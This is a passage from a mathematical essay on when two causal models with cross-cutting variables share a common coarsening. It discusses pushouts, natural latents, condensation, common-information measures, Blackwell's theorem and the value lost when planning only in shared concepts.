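These rules exclude the model a → (b, c) as a coarsening of A. In A's graph, c → (a, d) → b, merging b with c creates a loop with (a, d), although the only reason for the arrow into (a, d) is d, which the coarse model ignores. But A and B still have no pushout, because they share two other models:

- The single cluster (a, b, c, d), which one gets from either model by merging everything.
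- The model c → d. A's users delete b and read d off the pair (a, d). B's users delete a and read c off the pair (b, c).

A pushout would need to keep all four values because of the single cluster, and to have at least two variables because of c → d. As before, only (a, d) and (b, c) meet both requirements, and their graph has a loop.

### A theorem that pushouts always exist

A theorem in *Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It states that a category of causal models, which includes structural causal models as a special case, has all limits and colimits. Pushouts are colimits, so any two models obtained from a common source would have a pushout.

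The theorem is correct for the category that its proof uses, but that category keeps very little of a causal model. An object is a function F from the settings of the noise to the states of the endogenous variables. A map from F to F′ is a function h between noise settings and a function g between states, with g(F(u)) = F′(h(u)) for every noise setting u. The functions h and g are otherwise arbitrary. One can then construct pushouts separately for the noise settings and for the states, just as for sets, and the equation determines the function between them.

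Two causal models with opposite arrows can be the same object in this category. Let u be a coin flip, and compare

- a = u, b = a, in which a causes b, with
- b = u, a = b, in which b causes a.

Both models send each u to the state (u, u), so they define the same function. But setting a to 1 makes b equal to 1 in the first model, while in the second b remains a coin flip. A map that preserved the effects of setting individual variables would have to distinguish the two models. Mahadevan's framework represents interventions as maps from a modified model into the original, but it doesn't require a coarsening to match the interventions on one model with those on the other.

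For the four-variable models A and B, the pushout in this category is the function that sends each noise setting to the values of a, b, c and d. It has no clusters and no arrows, so the loop never arises. It correctly describes the states that A and B share, but not what would happen if someone set one of the variables.

Mahadevan also suggests computing limits and colimits one equation at a time, by pairing the corresponding equations of two models. This requires the models to have corresponding variables, and cross-cutting models generally don't. For example, the pair (a, d) in A corresponds to no single variable of B.

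### Combining models at a given resolution

Two other lines of work relate several causal models through a common target model. They show what one can do with the target once it is given.

Schooltink and Zennaro's *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* considers researchers who want to model an ecosystem with four variables: predators, human hunters, deer and squirrels. Nobody has studied the whole system, but two existing models cover parts of it. One includes human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. The other includes wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. An embedding maps each of these models into part of the target. The first model's embedding keeps deer and squirrels unchanged and drops berry bushes. The second's adds wolves and eagles together to give predators, and red deer and fallow deer to give deer.

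The paper calls the general task the multi-resolution causal marginal problem. Its inputs are several causal models, a set of target variables and an assignment of each model's variables to the targets. A solution is a causal model of the target variables that is consistent with all the given models. The common resolution is therefore given, and the task is to find the equations.

The target in this example combines information from the two models. It isn't a shared coarsening of them, because one can't compute the number of predators from the first model or the number of hunters from the second. The models share the total number of deer and the number of squirrels, and this overlap is easy to find because the first model already includes the total number of deer. If it had separate variables for stags and hinds instead, the two ways of counting deer would cross-cut, and someone would have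 to notice that both add up to the same total before choosing that total as a target.

A consistent target also need not be unique. Schooltink and Zennaro show that several joint models, with different distributions, can be consistent with all the embeddings. They conjecture that the distributions are unique if at least one embedding constrains each causal link and each hidden common cause.

A common resolution is still useful for combining data. They simulated 2,000 samples from one model and 4,000 from the other, then estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution (zero for a perfect estimate), was 0.34 and 0.77 for the two datasets separately and 0.22 for the merged data.

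### Networks of agents with different models

*The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) places causal models in a network. Each node is an agent with its own model and no access to the others' models. The network is a sheaf, a structure that attaches data to each node and each link, with maps from each node's data to its links. The data are the probability distributions that a causal model can produce, with or without interventions.

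Each link carries the distributions of a third model, which is an interventionally consistent abstraction of both agents' models and so a shared coarsening in the sense used here. To communicate, one agent translates a distribution into the terms of the shared model, and the other embeds the result in its own model. This loses any detail that the shared model lacks, so a distribution sent to a neighbour and back may return changed.

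In one example, agent 1 has three variables, agent 2 has five and agent 3 has three. Agents 1 and 2 share a model with a single variable X, which depends on two of agent 1's variables and on the first three of agent 2's. Agents 2 and 3 share a single variable Y, which depends on the last three of agent 2's variables and on two of agent 3's. Agent 1's knowledge reaches agent 3 only through X, agent 2's model and Y.

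D'Acunto and Battiloro draw a link only where a shared abstraction exists. They take that abstraction as given and don't require it to be the finest one, so two agents who share a great deal could have a link that carries very little. A pushout would be the natural choice, since the agents could recover every other model they share from it. But agents with the four-variable models A and B have no pushout if they insist on an acyclic model. A link that carries a → (b, c) would let them compare predictions about the effect of a on b, but not about the effect of c on d.

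The later framework in *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) links two models only if one is an abstraction of the other. Each link carries the finer model's distributions, up to the order of its variables. The map from the finer model to the link leaves that model's distributions unchanged, while the map from the coarser model embeds its distributions in the finer model's terms. In a financial application, D'Acunto and colleagues build a trading system of five agents that work with industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation, and recover the network with high precision from the agents' distributions.

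Cross-cutting models can't have a direct link in this framework, because neither is an abstraction of the other. They can only communicate through other models in the network, such as a finer model that both of them abstract or a shared coarsening. The learning procedure only finds links between the models it receives, so someone would have to construct the shared coarsening of A and B and add it as a separate agent.

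## Approximate sharing when exact sharing fails

Every construction so far has required A and B to agree on the shared label in every state that can occur, which real measurements rarely allow. Suppose A and B take the air pressure, high or low, from different barometers. High and low pressure are equally common, and each barometer is independently wrong about 0.5 percent of the time, so the readings disagree 1 percent of the time. The readings have 0.919 bits of mutual information, out of a possible one. But all four combinations of readings occur, so the compatibility graph is connected and the models share only the trivial coarsening. Karakasis and Saad note that Gács and Körner's exact measure is zero for most distributions of practical interest.

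### Labels that both models nearly determine

One can relax the definition by allowing a small error. Call W an approximate shared label with error ε if

H(W | A) ≤ ε and H(W | B) ≤ ε,

where A and B stand for the states of the two models. The leftover entropy H(W | A) is the average uncertainty about W, in bits, of someone who knows A's state. With ε = 0, W is the label of an exact shared coarsening. If W is the reading of A's barometer, A's users have no uncertainty about it and B's users have 0.081 bits. A leftover entropy of ε bits means that the best guess is wrong at most ε/2 of the time, and here it is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

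The relaxed definition also removes the abrupt change in the lake example, where any positive probability for state 3 erased the distinction between clear and murky water. If state 3 occurs once in a thousand observations and the other five states are equally common, A's full label (clear, murky or frozen) is a shared label with an error of 0.009 bits.

However, there is no longer a single finest shared label. On the 16-state staircase, where the exact common part is trivial, we can group A's eight pairs into runs of neighbours and use the run as the label. B's users are uncertain about the label only when their block straddles a boundary between two runs. Each boundary adds 1/8 of a bit to the error, because the straddling block has probability 1/8 and leaves one bit of uncertainty.

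| Runs | Pairs in each run | Information in the label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 0.125 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 0.375 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 0.875 bits |

Suppose we tolerate an error of 0.2 bits. A single boundary can go in seven places, and all seven resulting labels qualify. But any label from which two of them can be computed has an error of at least 0.25 bits. So no qualifying label yields all the others, and someone has to choose where to put the boundary. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues found the same kind of failure for binary strings.

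The contrast with exact sharing is greater in a longer staircase. With 1,000 states, a label that divides them into two halves has an error of only 0.002 bits, although the exact common part is still trivial.

### Mediators and redundant variables

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one person's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, which are variables that a model adds to account for what people observe. Two conditions matter:

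- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known, so it explains everything they have in common. For a latent variable M, the error is I(X₁; X₂ | M), the mutual information that remains once M is known.
- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone determines the latent variable. For a latent variable R, the error is the larger of H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂).

Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ is a mediator, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ adds no information about it. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without observing either variable. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a **natural latent**. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk does not help predict the state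 of a distant one.

The first theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. If R is redundant, then R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If M is a mediator, then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given M. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given M, so it can take only one value for each value of M.

With errors, the bound is H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but for two observables one can also derive it by splitting the leftover entropy in two:

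H(R | M) = H(R | M, X₁) + I(R; X₁ | M).

1. The first term is at most H(R | X₁), since knowing M as well can only help, so it is at most ε_red.
2. The second term is at most what X₁ reveals about R and X₂ together. That is I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is at most ε_med, plus what X₁ reveals about R once M and X₂ are known, which is at most ε_red.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since one can compute it from any other mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, since one can compute any other redundant variable from it. Two natural latents for the same observables determine each other.

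Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the errors with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median (whether most flips were heads), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first median is almost redundant, with 0.058 bits of entropy left over, because the second batch usually has the same median. Most of this entropy comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell point out that tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. Averaging the uncertainty about the median over all biases gives the true figure, about 0.041 bits.

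### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose Alice and Bob both use latent variables that mediate between X₁ and X₂. By the second theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The first theorem gives this guarantee if her latent is natural. Conversely, if she has the guarantee, it must hold even when Bob uses X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Her latent must therefore be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately, which makes it redundant.

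The theorem has three premises, and cross-cutting models can violate any of them. Alice and Bob must agree on what the two observables are, they must make the same predictions about them, and Bob's latent must account for the whole connection between the observables. A coarse model built for another purpose may violate the third premise.

The choice of observables can also determine whether a natural latent exists. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. If each roll is a separate observable, the bias is far from redundant, because a single roll reveals very little about it. But if the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are the other, each half gives a good estimate of the bias.

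### Natural latents and the common part

If X₁ is A's state and X₂ is B's state, a redundant variable is a label that one can compute from either model, so it is a common coarsening. The finest such label is the component label of the compatibility graph. An exact natural latent therefore exists only if the component label is also a mediator, meaning that within each component A's state carries no information about B's. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as independence given "the value of a deterministic constraint" between the variables.

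The lake models fail this test. Even when the lake is known to be open water, its clarity gives 1/3 of a bit of information about its nutrients, so "open water or ice" is redundant but not a mediator. The pollster's and organiser's totals come much closer to passing. Suppose that all ballot patterns with the same overall total are equally likely. Both models determine the overall total exactly, so its redundancy error is zero, but its mediation error is slightly above zero. If exactly two people vote yes, the chance that they share a district is 10 in 32 if they belong to the same social group and 1 in 3 if they don't. This difference amounts to only 0.0003 bits. By the first theorem, any variable that fully explains the connection between group totals and district totals must determine the overall total exactly.

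For the barometers, the actual air pressure is an approximate natural latent. The readings are independent once one knows it, and either reading determines it to within 0.046 bits. The exact common part misses it entirely. Two years after Gács and Körner, Aaron Wyner proposed a measure that does not. As Karakasis and Saad explain, Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry in order to make two others independent. In the terms used here, he looked for the smallest mediator, while Gács and Körner looked for the largest redundant variable. For the barometers:

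| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács and Körner's common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 |
| Wyner's common information | 0.990 |

The three quantities always come in this order, and they are equal exactly when a natural latent exists. Their common value is then the latent's entropy.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every observable reveals. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts, some of which concern many observables and others only a few. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an imagined information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags naming the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise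 the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables called givens, and the notebooks are latent variables. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the notebooks the clerk fetches to answer them. Because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with a specialised one, the specialised one only has to contain what the general ones leave out. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the system is a perfect condensation.

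Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". One can file the words in three ways:

- **Each word separately.** A question about the first two words costs 4 bits, although together they have an entropy of only 3, because both notebooks include the topic.
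- **The topic under all three words, and each word's remaining bit under that word.** Every question costs exactly its entropy.
- **The topic under the second and third words only.** The first word's notebook must then repeat the topic, and a question about the first two words again costs 4 bits.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem concerns two people who have each condensed the same givens into a system of tagged notebooks. For any set of tags, each system has a group of notebooks with at least those tags. If both systems are perfect, the combined contents of either group determine those of the other. If both are nearly perfect, each group nearly determines the other, although information may end up in neighbouring notebooks.

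The theorem assumes that the two people have the same givens, assign them the same joint distribution, and can each reconstruct every given from the notebooks tagged with it. It also assumes that both organise their notebooks efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell require less of Bob, whose latent can contain any amount of unnecessary detail as long as it mediates.

If A and B have cross-cutting concepts, either their users started from different givens or at least one model arranges the information inefficiently. The pollster wanted to answer questions about age and the organiser wanted to answer questions about districts, so their givens differed. Demski points out that choosing the givens already imposes a conceptual frame, so agreement under the theorem depends on first agreeing about what to ask.

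An exact natural latent can be turned into a perfect condensation by filing the latent under every observable and each observable separately under its own tag. With an approximate natural latent, the excess cost of any question is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error. This follows from the definitions, because the excess is the uncertainty about the latent that remains given the answers, plus any dependence between the answers that the latent doesn't explain.

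The reverse isn't always possible. In Kirchner's example, the topic is a natural latent for the three words. But suppose the first two words are also always both singular or both plural, at random, and the third word doesn't indicate which. Then no variable can be natural for all three. One that omits grammatical number fails to explain why the first two words match, and one that includes it can't be determined from the third word. A condensation can put grammatical number in a notebook tagged with the first two words.

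Some sets of givens have no good condensation. Demski mentions this limit without giving an example, but the xor construction from the one-time pad is one. Let the three answers be x, y and x xor y, where x and y are independent fair coin flips. Any one answer has one bit of entropy, and any two have two bits. In a perfect condensation, answering two questions together would therefore take as many bits as answering them separately, so no notebook with any content could have more than one tag. Answering all three questions would then take 3 bits, although x and y determine all three answers and have only 2 bits of entropy. For any arrangement of the notebooks, some set of questions takes at least a quarter of a bit more to answer than the entropy of its answers.

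Kirchner also scored concepts taken from the internal activations of small language models. He compared sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few features from a large set, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven planted on-or-off concepts, the sparse autoencoder came 86 percent of the way to the best possible score and did much better than principal component analysis. Principal component analysis did better in a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used each feature for a single word. Kirchner did not test the objectivity theorem, but he suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags.

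### Estimating a common part from samples

The exact common part is very hard to estimate from noisy data. If paired barometer readings agree 99 percent of the time, someone who builds the compatibility graph from 100 pairs has a 37 percent chance of seeing no disagreement and concluding that the models share everything. With 500 pairs, that chance is below 1 percent, and they will almost certainly conclude that the models share nothing. Neither conclusion reflects how often the readings agree.

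A more stable approach is to look for a function of A's state and a function of B's that correlate as strongly as possible. Harold Hotelling introduced the linear version, canonical correlation analysis, in 1936. It can be applied to labels by giving each label its own 0-or-1 variable, since linear combinations of these variables cover every function of the labels. If the best correlation is exactly 1, the two functions match in every state and the models have a nontrivial common coarsening. The barometer readings have a correlation of 0.98, and so does the best pair of functions on the 16-state staircase. Noise that destroys the exact common part therefore lowers this measure only slightly.

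Karakasis and Saad describe a use of canonical correlation analysis in mobile networks. Two neighbouring base stations both receive faint signals from phones near the boundary between them, and each also receives much stronger signals from phones close to it. Searching for the strongest signals would miss the faint ones, but canonical correlation analysis can pick them out because only they reach both stations.

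For data such as images, linear combinations are usually not enough. The *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) uses neural networks instead. An autoencoder learns to compress an input into a short code and to reconstruct the input from that code. In this version, each code has a common part and a private part, and training penalises differences between the common parts of two related inputs. Because the networks must also reconstruct the inputs, they can't make the common parts agree by holding them constant. On data sets with known shared factors, the method measured the common information accurately.

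Karakasis and Saad emphasise another problem with flexible functions. A network with enough freedom can make its two outputs agree on the training data even if the inputs have nothing in common. In the extreme case, it could memorise every pair and give both members the same arbitrary label. Testing on new pairs exposes memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the functions have found the factor the user had in mind. Karakasis and Saad discuss recent theorems that guarantee this under certain conditions. One key condition is again mediation, meaning that the two inputs are independent once the common factor is known. The guarantees therefore apply in roughly the cases where the common factor is close to a natural latent.

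### How causal errors grow along a chain

Leftover entropy is an average over states, weighted by how often they occur, and interventions can change those frequencies. If someone fixes the needle of B's barometer at "high", B's reading no longer carries information about A's, and the leftover entropy of the shared label rises from 0.081 bits to 1 bit. A label that works well for observers can be useless after an intervention, so causal models need a separate error for each permitted intervention.

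The shared model's own predictions also contain an error. The proof that the finest common coarsening is consistent assumed that merged causes have exactly equal effects. Suppose instead that their effects may differ slightly. Let the distance between two interventions be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of shared effects. If A and B merge only causes within a distance ε of each other, two causes joined by a chain of L links can be as far apart as Lε, up to the maximum distance of 1.

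Suppose the 16 states of the staircase are the settings of a dial, and ε = 0.02. The chain from setting 1 to setting 16 has 15 links, so these two settings can differ by up to 0.30. They differ by that much if setting k causes some effect with probability 0.20 + 0.02k, which rises from 0.22 to 0.52. A and B can each predict this probability to within 0.01 for any setting, by using the midpoint of the probabilities in each block. The shared model has to merge all 16 settings, so its best single prediction, 0.37, is wrong by up to 0.15.

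Rischel and Weichwald showed that the errors of successive coarsenings at most add up, but a shared model can still be inaccurate when A and B are accurate. The step from the dial to A has an error of 0.01, but the step from A to the shared model has an error of 0.14. The total is small only if both errors are small, and the accuracy of A and B doesn't ensure that the second one is.

The error depends on the length of the chains rather than on the number of causes. Suppose the dial's settings form a grid, with A recording only the row and B only the column. Any two settings are at most two links apart, one along the row and one along the column, so settings in the shared block differ by at most 2ε however large the grid is. The risk of a large error is greatest for models like those on the staircase, whose blocks each overlap only one or two blocks of the other model.

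If a chain is too long, one can break it, for example by dividing the dial into settings 1 to 8 and 9 to 16 and predicting probabilities of 0.29 and 0.45. A's users can always tell which half they are in, and their error falls from 0.15 to 0.07. B's users cannot tell setting 8 from setting 9, so someone has to assign the block containing both to one of the halves. If it goes to the lower half, the prediction for setting 9 is wrong by 0.09, which is still better than 0.15. However, the shared model now contains a boundary that B doesn't have.

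### Measures of abstraction error

Published measures differ in what they compare and in whether they use an average or the worst case. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) builds on a measure by Rischel. For every intervention on a coarse variable, it uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure the gap between the two sides of the consistency equation. This distance is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The abstraction error is the largest gap over all interventions and all pairs of separate sets of coarse variables that depend on each other.

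In their example, a fine model includes environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer, and a coarse model omits stress. The chance of cancer is 12 percent after an intervention that prevents smoking and 62 percent after one that imposes it. A coarse model that predicts these chances has no error. One that predicts 20 and 70 percent has an error of 0.077, which is the Jensen–Shannon distance for the first prediction. The distance for the second is only 0.060, although both predictions are 8 percentage points too high, because this distance gives more weight to errors about improbable events. The distance used above for the dial would be 0.08 in both cases.

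Zennaro and colleagues note that merging everything into a single state is always an optimal solution if one minimises only the abstraction error, because the error is then zero. They therefore add a second term for lost information, with a weight λ that users choose. To compute this term, they estimate the fine distribution by spreading the probability of each coarse state evenly over its fine states, then measure the distance from the true distribution. In the smoking example the loss is about 0.44.

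This second term doesn't always exclude the trivial solution. If all the fine states are equally likely, spreading the probability of the single coarse state evenly over them recovers the fine distribution. The one-state model then has no abstraction error and no measured loss, although it distinguishes nothing. Leftover entropy has a similar weakness as a measure of sharing, since every model determines a constant. Mediation error avoids this weakness because a constant explains none of the dependence between A and B.

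| Measure | Average or worst case | Value for the trivial coarsening |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover entropy given A or B | Average over one distribution | 0 |
| Mediation error | Average over one distribution | The full mutual information of A and B |
| Abstraction error | Worst case over interventions | 0 |
| Information loss, as Zennaro and colleagues define it | Compares two distributions without intervention | 0 if all fine states are equally likely, otherwise positive |

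None of these measures accounts for which information is lost. Mediation error increases with any unexplained connection between A and B, whether or not the connection matters to anyone, and is unaffected by distinctions that only A makes and that have no bearing on B's state. Zennaro and colleagues mention that one could give more weight to the more important parts of a system, but their measure treats every fine state alike.

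## Which valued distinctions are lost, and at what cost

Suppose someone states their values in the concepts of A. Their utility function U assigns a number to each state of A, and therefore to each fine state. If U assigns different numbers to two states of A that every shared coarsening merges, nobody can state U in shared terms.

### The survival test

A distinction is any function d that labels the fine states, such as "clear or not clear". It survives in a shared coarsening if one can read the label off the coarse state. A distinction survives in some shared coarsening exactly when one can compute it from A's state alone and also from B's state alone. The proof has two directions:

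1. Suppose d survives in a shared coarsening with maps f from A and g from B. Then some function k gives d(s) = k(f(τ_A(s))) = k(g(τ_B(s))) for every fine state s. The first expression computes d from A's state, and the second computes it from B's.
2. Suppose that d(s) = u(τ_A(s)) = v(τ_B(s)) for every s. Then u and v satisfy the equation that defines a shared coarsening, and its coarse states are the labels themselves.

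Every shared coarsening merges all the states in each component of the compatibility graph, so a distinction d survives exactly when it is constant on each component. A utility function stated in A's concepts therefore survives only if it gives the same value to all of A's states in the same component. Otherwise it is lost, even if B's users can guess its value 99 percent of the time.

Few utility functions pass. In the lake example, a utility function on A's states has three free values, but it passes only if clear and murky have equal values, which leaves two. The pollster's function has 39,304 free values, of which only 100 remain if it is to pass. If the pollster's utility is a weighted sum of the three group totals, the weights must be equal, because moving a yes vote from one group to another changes the weighted sum by the difference between the two groups' weights but leaves the overall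 total unchanged. A function that gives every state of A a different value passes only if B refines A, which never happens with cross-cutting models.

### Losses that come from the causal graph

A distinction that fails this test is missing from every shared model, whatever its causal graph. Requiring the graph to be acyclic can remove further distinctions. In the system where a causes b and c causes d, models A and B keep every value, so every distinction passes the test. The only obstacle to keeping them all in an acyclic shared model is the loop between the two models' chained clusters.

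Suppose that b = 1 and d = 1 are worth one point each, and that setting either a or c to 1 subtracts 0.2 points. Setting a to 1 raises the chance that b = 1 from 50 to 90 percent, and setting c to 1 does the same for d = 1, so each action has a net gain of 0.2 points. Of the acyclic shared models, a → (b, c) predicts only the gain from setting a, c → (a, d) predicts only the gain from setting c, and the single cluster predicts neither. Someone who can use only one of these models therefore misses out on at least 0.2 points.

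Using the two smaller models side by side avoids this loss, because the score is a sum of one term from each. But if the only reward were for b and d both being 1, neither model could represent that reward.

### The lake with values attached

Suppose clear water is worth 10, murky water 0 and a frozen lake 6, and all six fine states are equally likely. A planner can bring about any state of the model they use, and the fine states within that state then occur in their usual proportions.

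| Concepts the planner uses | Expected values | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | clear 10, murky 0, frozen 6 | clear | 10 |
| B's | low 10, medium 5, high 0, ice 6 | low | 10 |
| Shared | open water 5, ice 6 | ice | 6 |

The planner restricted to shared concepts chooses ice and forgoes 4 points. A planner using B's full model gets the best possible result by aiming for low nutrients, even though B has no concept of clear water. The whole loss therefore comes from restricting the planner to shared concepts, not from B's missing concept. B's planner does need the average value of each of B's states, which depends on how often each state occurs with clear, murky or frozen water.

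In other cases, value is also lost because B lacks A's distinctions. On the 16-state staircase, let the pair {7,8} be worth 1 and all of A's other pairs 0. A's planner gets 1. B's planner can aim for {6,7} or {8,9} and gets 1/2 on average. The shared model has only one state, which is worth 1/8. So using B instead of A loses 1/2, and the restriction to shared concepts loses another 3/8. On a staircase with 2m states, B's planner still gets 1/2, while the shared model's value falls to 1/m.

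The value of 5 for open water is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how often open water is clear. The upstream sluice gate from the third section changes this:

| Setting | Clear | Murky | Ice | True expected value | Value if open water counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 30% | 20% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| b | 50% | 30% | 20% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| c | 35% | 45% | 20% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
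| d | 20% | 20% | 60% | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The shared model predicts the chance of ice correctly for every setting. But open water is worth 6.25 on average after setting a and about 4.4 after setting c, so no single value is right for both. A planner who values open water at 5 chooses setting d and forgoes 0.6 points.

### The case for accepting the loss

The best reason to plan in shared concepts is that both parties can check every statement that uses them. If a planner promises open water, A's users can look at the lake and B's users can measure its nutrients, and they will always agree on whether the planner kept the promise. If the planner promises clear water, B's users can't tell whether the promise was kept when nutrients are medium, which is a third of the time. A's users can't check a promise of low nutrients either, because water can be clear when nutrients are medium. In Aumann's terms,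 the two groups can have common knowledge that the lake is open water, but never that it is clear.

This matters most when the parties have reason to distrust each other, or when a correlation might stop holding. B's planner relies on low-nutrient water always being clear. If a storm stirred up mud in a low-nutrient lake, a report of open water would still be correct, but B's users would report success while A's users saw murky water.

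However, both parties can check only the description, and they can't confirm from the words "open water" that it is worth 5. Restricting what people report also doesn't have to restrict what they plan. B's planner can aim for low nutrients while promising only open water. Both A's and B's users can verify that promise, and A's users also get their clear water. The 4 points are lost only if the plan itself has to use shared concepts, for instance because both sides must be able to check its target.

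### Blackwell's theorem

The planners above choose a state. Other decision-makers observe one and then act, and a theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell describes what coarsening does to them. Suppose someone learns which block of a partition contains the true fine state and then chooses an action. The payoff depends on the action and the fine state. For partitions, the theorem has two parts:

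- If P refines Q, then P's users can do at least as well as Q's users in every decision problem. They can work out Q's block from their own and act as Q's users would.
- If P doesn't refine Q, then Q's users do strictly better in some decision problem. Some block of P contains two states that Q separates. Offer one point for naming the correct block of Q. Q's users always win, while P's users sometimes lose, provided both states have positive probability.

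Coarsening therefore never helps a decision-maker, and any coarsening that merges states leaves them worse off in some decision. Suppose a trip to swim in the lake gains 3 points if the water is clear and loses 3 points otherwise. People who see A's state before deciding gain 1 point on average, and people who see B's state gain 0.5. People who learn only whether the lake is open water or ice gain nothing, because open water is clear only half the time.

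The full theorem also covers noisy reports. One report is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by relabelling the results, possibly at random. The theorem states that one report is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that garbling never helps, but he proved the converse only for choices between two hypotheses. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the converse for finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finite cases.

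*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof of the converse. A strategy assigns a probability to each action in each true state, and the strategies available with a given report form a convex set. If the second report isn't a garbling of the first, it allows a strategy outside the first report's set. A plane separates that strategy from the set, and the plane's coefficients define payoffs under which the second report does better than the first.

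If payoffs can depend on any fine state, neither of two cross-cutting models is better than the other for every decision. But if payoffs depend only on A's state, as they do here, A is at least as good as B for every decision. Someone who sees only whether the water is clear or murky could flip a coin to write down "low" or "medium" when it is clear, and "medium" or "high" when it is murky. Their notes would be as good a guide to clarity as B's measurements. Green and Stokey (1978) point out in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* that a more informative partition need not refine a less informative one. They also prove that one can always represent the two reports on a larger set of states where the more informative one does refine the other. For the lake, each state in the larger set would include the coin flip along with the clarity.

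The theorem is about coarsening a report after the measurement. But coarsening what the instrument responds to can help, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows. In its example, a system has states 0, 1 and 2. One action earns a point in state 1, another earns a point in state 2, and no action earns a point in state 0. A sensor always reads 1 in state 2, reads 1 two thirds of the time in state 1, and never reads 1 in state 0. The best strategy earns 3/8 of a point on average.

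Now suppose that whenever the state is 0 or 1, the sensor responds to one of the two chosen at random. The average rises to 1/2 because the sensor confuses state 1 with state 2 less often. It also confuses state 1 with state 0 more often, but that doesn't lower the average. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the change amounts to building a different sensor. The theorem does apply to users of A and B, because they coarsen labels they have already read.

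It also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) discusses a family of other rules under which a more informative report leads to a worse result in some decision problem.

Noise can also rule out a best common coarsening. Two partitions always have a finest one, but *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) proves that two noisy reports can lack a most informative common garbling. The approximate labels in the last section had a similar problem.

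### The price of restoring one distinction

If exact agreement erases a distinction that someone values, they can ask how much disagreement would restore it. Each edge of the compatibility graph has a weight equal to the probability of the fine states that produce it. The lake's path has four edges of weight 1/6, and the edge between frozen and ice has weight 1/3.

One can restore the distinction between clear and murky by giving every state of A and every state of B one of two labels, with different labels for clear and murky. A's users and B's users then disagree about the label in exactly those fine states whose edge joins dots with different labels. The smallest possible chance of disagreement is therefore the smallest total weight of edges whose removal disconnects clear from murky. Such a set of edges is called a minimum cut, and standard network-flow algorithms find it quickly.

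On the lake, the only route from clear to murky goes through medium, so the price is 1/6. There are three ways to pay it:

- **Set aside state 2.** Medium nutrients then count as murky, and the two models disagree when the water is clear and nutrients are medium.
- **Set aside state 3.** Medium nutrients then count as clear, and the models disagree when the water is murky and nutrients are medium.
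- **Split B's medium category.** B's users move its murky part, which has probability 1/6, into a new category. Nobody has to set any state aside, but B's users must check the water's clarity whenever nutrients are medium.

The first two cuts have the same weight but different consequences for the planner. If B's users set aside state 2 and aim for "clear", they aim for low nutrients and get 10. If they set aside state 3, they aim for low or medium nutrients and get 6.7 on average, barely better than ice. The minimum cut measures how often the models disagree, so a planner still has to compare the values of cuts with equal weight.

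Separating two states never requires cutting edges with a total probability greater than that of the rarer state, since cutting all of that state's edges is always enough. On an n by n grid, where A records the row and B the column, separating two rows requires cutting edges with total probability 1/n, the full probability of a row. This is the worst case, because the column gives no information about the row. On the 16-state staircase, separating any two of A's pairs requires cutting a probability of only 1/16, half that of a pair. With 2m states the required probability is 1/(2m), so it approaches zero as the staircase grows.

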